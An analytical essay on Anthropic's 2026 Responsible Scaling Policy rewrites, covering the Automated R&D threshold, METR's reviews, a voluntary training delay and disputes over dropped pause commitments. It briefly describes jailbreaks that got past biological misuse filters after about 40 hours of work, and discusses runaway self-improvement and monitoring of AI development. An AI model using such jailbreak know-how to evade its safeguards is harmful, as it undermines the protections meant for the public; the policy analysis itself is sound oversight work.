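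Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold. Instead of asking whether a model could do one junior researcher's job, Anthropic now asked whether its models could replace all its researchers or were dramatically accelerating AI progress. The new threshold was much harder to reach, and Anthropic adopted it just when it had become hard to rule out that its models met the old one. Anthropic kept the concern about models pursuing their own goals under a separate heading.

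The company's first Risk Report, also from February, rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating.

### The new threshold and its rewordings

Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the Automated R&D threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

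The second route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. Anthropic compares the pace with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even faster progress.

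"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year, so models' effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9x. These gains multiply, so two years of progress is 9 × 9 = 81x, not 18x. The 9x is only an illustration, so the 81x can't be compared directly with the older policy's benchmark of roughly 1,000x.

Anthropic has reworded this route twice. Version 3.0 described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 excluded that reading, which would have triggered the threshold sooner because productivity can double without progress doubling. Anthropic's web page said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but its changelog acknowledged "some substantive changes". Calling the change to this route a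 "clarification" seems fair, because the original wording was about progress.

Version 3.4 went further by excluding cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. For example, progress might have slowed from 9x to 3x a year without AI tools, but those tools keep it at 9x. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because 9x would otherwise have taken two years, but the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic excluded such cases because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that.

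The reasoning is respectable, but the change modestly loosened the policy. People inside or outside the company had evidently thought the earlier text might cover this case, and after July 2026 the text clearly did not. The change does not appear to have been a way to avoid the threshold altogether, since Anthropic declared four months later that the threshold had been met.

### METR's review and the November determination

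In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic maintained that it had not met the threshold, though the technology news site SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident than before. The report's public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2.

METR read the private version and agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that figures in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and that Anthropic had written there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". With the 9x baseline from the policy's example, an acceleration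 of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76x in a year, against the 81x required, and no measurement in this field is precise enough to distinguish the two.

Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. However, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it.

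Cotra was relying on a broader study that METR published the same day. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word for much of what it found.

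Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed if a crossing was plausible and the company could not rule it out. Under version 3.4, Anthropic treats the threshold as met only "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds. This reverses the burden of proof, so doubt alone no longer obliges the company to act, and METR's finding had no automatic effect.

Five days later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic itself stated that it had met the threshold. It did so in the second amendment to its S-1 (the registration document for its stock-market listing), which Zinner quotes. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and the overall pace of its progress, not on the performance of its current models. In the first amendment, eight days earlier, it had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

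In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. This seems to conflict with the filing, but both can be true because the card assesses one model and the filing concerns the company's expected pace. It makes sense for the policy to allow a finding based on expectations, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already done.

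Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed only those would have missed the most important threshold decision since May 2025.

### What the threshold required and what Anthropic chose to do

Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to do fairly little. Version 3.4 lists plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble, assess alignment regularly, and improve internal testing for jailbreaks. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. But the list summarizes plans set out elsewhere, mostly in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

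Anthropic's firmest duty is to obtain a full external review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the Automated R&D threshold. Because the November determination was based on expected progress, it is unclear whether any existing model triggers this duty.

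Version 3.4 does not require a pause at this point. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. It recommends that the whole industry have security strong enough to stop leading states, but does not commit to reaching that level alone. Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold, AI R&D-5, required at least ASL-4 security against theft by states. If Anthropic lacked that security, it would have had to restrict deployment and further scaling.

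The delay that followed was therefore voluntary. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

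Since version 3.1, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause even when the text does not require it. Because the training delay is voluntary, the company can also end it at any time without showing that its safeguards are ready. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay's value will depend mostly on how much Anthropic improves its security and alignment before January.

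## The 2026 rewrite and the dispute over loosened commitments

The November delay was voluntary because Anthropic had stopped requiring such delays nine months earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits that commitment.

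### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 centers on a table with two columns of safeguards. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The other lists safeguards it thinks every leading developer should implement, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's own plans nearly match its recommendations for the industry on models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. It will keep its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry standard. The plans and recommendations differ more for more dangerous models. For models that could help create weapons worse than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Anthropic itself plans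 to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and to advise policymakers. For automated research, it recommends controls strict enough to stop even a developer's own chief executive from misusing a model, but does not promise equivalent controls itself.

Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with its ongoing assessment of cyberattack skills. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this. The company kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the system for reporting noncompliance and the yearly outside review of procedure.

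The 2026 rewrite added the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the Risk Report and a rule on external review. Review is compulsory only for significantly redacted reports on highly capable models. Reviewers see an almost unredacted report and have 30 days to comment. They may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. METR's misalignment review would not have met that standard, because Anthropic had the right to veto it.

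In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky gives two reasons for setting the trigger so high. An unreasonable reviewer could do lasting damage, since Anthropic could hardly argue in public about private details, and few organisations have both the expertise and enough independence from the company. He concedes that the trigger should ideally be somewhat lower.

### Promises that depend on competitors

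Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Can it force a delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that risk is contained | To match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until Anthropic catches up |
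| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither of the two promises that can force a delay applies if even one careless rival is close to the frontier, because Anthropic is then not safely ahead and not all of its rivals are careful. Anthropic gives this same situation as its reason for the rewrite, so the promises apply mainly in circumstances it considers less likely. Even then, they apply only if Anthropic has strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards, which it will rarely have.

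Karnofsky describes the promises as a signal of intentions and rates both their benefits and their drawbacks as "pretty low". He thinks a stricter rule, such as pausing unless rivals are known to be reckless, could commit Anthropic to a sacrifice that nobody considers wise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

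### The argument for the rewrite

Anthropic began its case by assessing whether its hopes from 2023 had been met. It had hoped the policy would force it to build safeguards, and it counted that a success because the ASL-3 standard had led to better filters against weapons misuse. It had also hoped rivals would follow, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents.

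Anthropic's other two hopes mostly failed. It had expected that crossing a threshold would help convince other companies and governments of the danger, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. It had also expected governments to be ready to help by the time the hardest safeguards were required, but government action, in its words, "has moved slowly".

Critics dispute part of this success. In the discussion under Karnofsky's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that anyone could get a dangerous answer out of any model with roughly ten hours' work. Another commenter pointed out that the attack Habryka cited involved chemical weapons, which the filters did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that attack agreed, but added that a later attack, which took about 40 hours of work, got past the biological filters until a patch stopped it. That much work would deter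 a casual user but not a determined group.

From these results Anthropic argued for the rewrite in four steps.

Hardly anyone disputes that risk depends on what every developer does, but this was just as true in 2023. Anthropic made its promise knowing that rivals might not be careful, and then cited careless rivals as the reason to drop it. This is the most damaging charge against the rewrite, because a promise of restraint matters most under competition.

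Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He points out that METR's first essay on them already allowed companies to continue if others rushed ahead, as Anthropic's policy had since October 2024. He also says that the weak prospects for regulation were already known by 2026 and that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws. But he accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

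Habryka says Anthropic employees gave him that impression on more than a dozen occasions. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who replied that he had only been defending the clarity of the written conditions for a pause, and that his case for these policies had always depended on their becoming law, which he now considers extremely unlikely. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them. Although the comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic changed the policy openly and before it had to pause, it does fit the experience of people who had relied on the promise. Some of them chose where to work or what to campaign for partly because of it.

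If one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace. Kaplan made the same point to TIME in February 2026, arguing that it would help nobody if Anthropic alone stopped training. Williams and Freund see a drawback in giving up the option to pause, since a pause would be a credible signal of danger and might push governments to act. Karnofsky thinks that without clear proof of danger, a pause would instead make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He adds that a proposal to stop racing is most credible when it comes from the developer in the lead.

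He may well be right about a pause lasting years. The argument is much weaker for short pauses, such as the delay Anthropic chose in November without waiting for anyone. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances and has described them in a private document. Habryka asked him to publish it, which would give outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

**No company can build the strongest safeguards alone.** Anthropic quotes RAND's finding that Security Level 5, RAND's top standard, is "currently not possible". But Anthropic recommends one level below that to the industry, so the quotation is weaker evidence than it seems. Karnofsky's reason is better. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the weights from state programmes by then without a pause, perhaps of years, or a comparable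 slowdown.

Habryka agrees that the security goal was unachievable, and complains that employees dismissed him when he made the same point long ago. When another commenter objected that the US government trusts Claude with classified material, others replied that copies of the weights are also stored in many data centres connected to the internet.

So this step is probably true, but it does not support the rewrite on its own. A company that cannot protect a dangerous model from theft has a reason not to promise protection, but it also has a reason not to build the model. To justify building the model without that promise, Anthropic also needs the previous step, about pausing alone.

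**The thresholds were too ambiguous to be persuasive.** More than nine months after activating ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that its models posed a high biological risk, but it also couldn't show that the risk was low. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and Karnofsky expects it to last a long time. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME he worried that without the old thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that would set off an alarm.

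Anthropic's answer is the Risk Report, in which it must admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. This is useful, but a company can publish such an admission and carry on as before. The old thresholds failed to convince outsiders, but they worked inside Anthropic despite the ambiguity. In May 2025, the company could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, and it acted anyway because the rule required it to.

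Karnofsky adds his own argument, which is the strongest of those offered. A finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced a ruinous pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he expected the pressure to grow. Removing the threat of a pause makes it easier to judge models honestly. Giving the decision to outsiders would have done the same while keeping the threat, though he says suitable outsiders are hard to find.

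He also thinks achievable goals motivate people more than impossible ones. When the company tried to prepare for ASL-4, he saw little of the urgency that had driven its work on ASL-3.

### Whether it was a U-turn

Kaplan denied to TIME that the rewrite was a "U-turn". His best evidence is the footnote added in October 2024, which already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival reached a threshold. On that view, Anthropic only moved a condition from the footnote to the main text.

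Anthropic's own description of the change is evidence against his view. Version 3.0 says the old policy promised acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The default also changed. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up, but it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It therefore no longer has to invoke an exception in a particular case, and admit the danger, to use weaker safeguards.

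Anthropic did reverse its position on the pause, and Kaplan's denial holds only for the policy's broader aims. The change loosened the policy more than any other revision had. It was not a breach, because the company replaced the promise before it required a pause.

### How outsiders judged it

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI writing in a personal capacity, gave the fullest assessment, without using scores. Their view was rather negative at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. They valued the reports for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally, and for explaining why the company decides to proceed, which they said no other leading company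 does in a structured way.

They worried most that some of the eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's might copy the weaker promises but not the reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals.

The frameworks those companies might weaken already scored poorly against practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), published two months before the rewrite, found a median score of 18%. A company that matched the best existing performance on every criterion would have scored only 54%. Nuclear power is a severe benchmark for a young industry, but most companies could raise their scores a great deal just by copying one another.

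Mowshowitz was much harsher than Williams and Freund. He concluded that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He wrote that it promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. He put most weight on the regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the points at which executives, the board or the trustees can block a major advance. Williams and Freund listed similar strengths. Mowshowitz differs from them mainly over whether disclosure can make up for a lost constraint.

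The dispute resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine actions he thought conflicted with Anthropic's stated concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes the rewrite and a separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote to meet its legal duties. Calvin called that framework weaker than the policy and said it has no binding rules on models used only inside the company. He also cited a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

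In a long reply, Amodei defended the rewrite and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, but accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other items better, including the draft bill. He spent most of the reply listing what he said Anthropic had done for safety even though it hurt its business, including supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, aggressively filtering biological requests and delaying its Mythos model. He also argued that a company at the frontier influences its rivals far more than one behind it.

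His list is good evidence that Anthropic often chooses caution, but it doesn't address Calvin's point that, after the rewrite, the company no longer has to. Williams and Freund had argued that if only collective action can control the risk, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does. Supporting SB 53 is consistent with that argument, but trying to override state law through the draft bill fits it badly.

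### The record so far

Karnofsky asked people to judge the new system by the documents it produces. Nothing in the policy forces a Roadmap to be good, he wrote, and missing a goal brings embarrassment and poor performance reviews, not a halt to training. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal that the company has finished or changed, so anyone can check the results:

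| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| First phase of a test environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
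| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Checks that training follows Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak search is the clearest success. Anthropic compared its automated system with outsiders competing for rewards, on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological weapons.

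Moving the date for the test environment looks harmless. Anthropic said ten days before the original deadline that broader security improvements were more urgent, and it met the new date.

Anthropic had less success with its goal on Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. It had promised to check a representative sample of its training data against the constitution, but it stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. It also tested its arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it had intended. Anthropic disclosed its reasons, and they were reasonable grounds for changing a method, but retiring the goal left its Roadmap with no dated alignment goal (Anthropic, 2026). The Roadmap still lists consistent alignment audits among the things the company expects to have mostly achieved by the time AI can automate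 research. Three weeks after retiring the goal, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research.

The Risk Reports appear to be on schedule. Anthropic published the first in February 2026 and another in August. The August report described the company's models as of 15 July, and version 3.4 allows at most 30 days between that date and publication, which would put the report inside the six-month limit. The next is due by February 2027. Even so, the August report's finding on automated research was out of date within three months.

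Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not the usual trigger applies. The trustees must also approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult the trustees. These changes tighten the policy and partly address the narrow trigger that Karnofsky regretted. But the review may be private, and the policy does not require anyone to disclose that the trustees asked for one.

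Version 3.4, in July, instead reduced access inside the company. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance were to see the unredacted report. Anthropic cut that to the present minimum of 200 employees, saying that some material is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows. That is plausible, and 200 people are still a lot of potential objectors. But Anthropic relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, the policy doesn't say who chooses the 200, and they will be a shrinking share of a growing workforce. Version 3.4 also required the public report to disclose redactions, which Anthropic says it had already done in the previous report.
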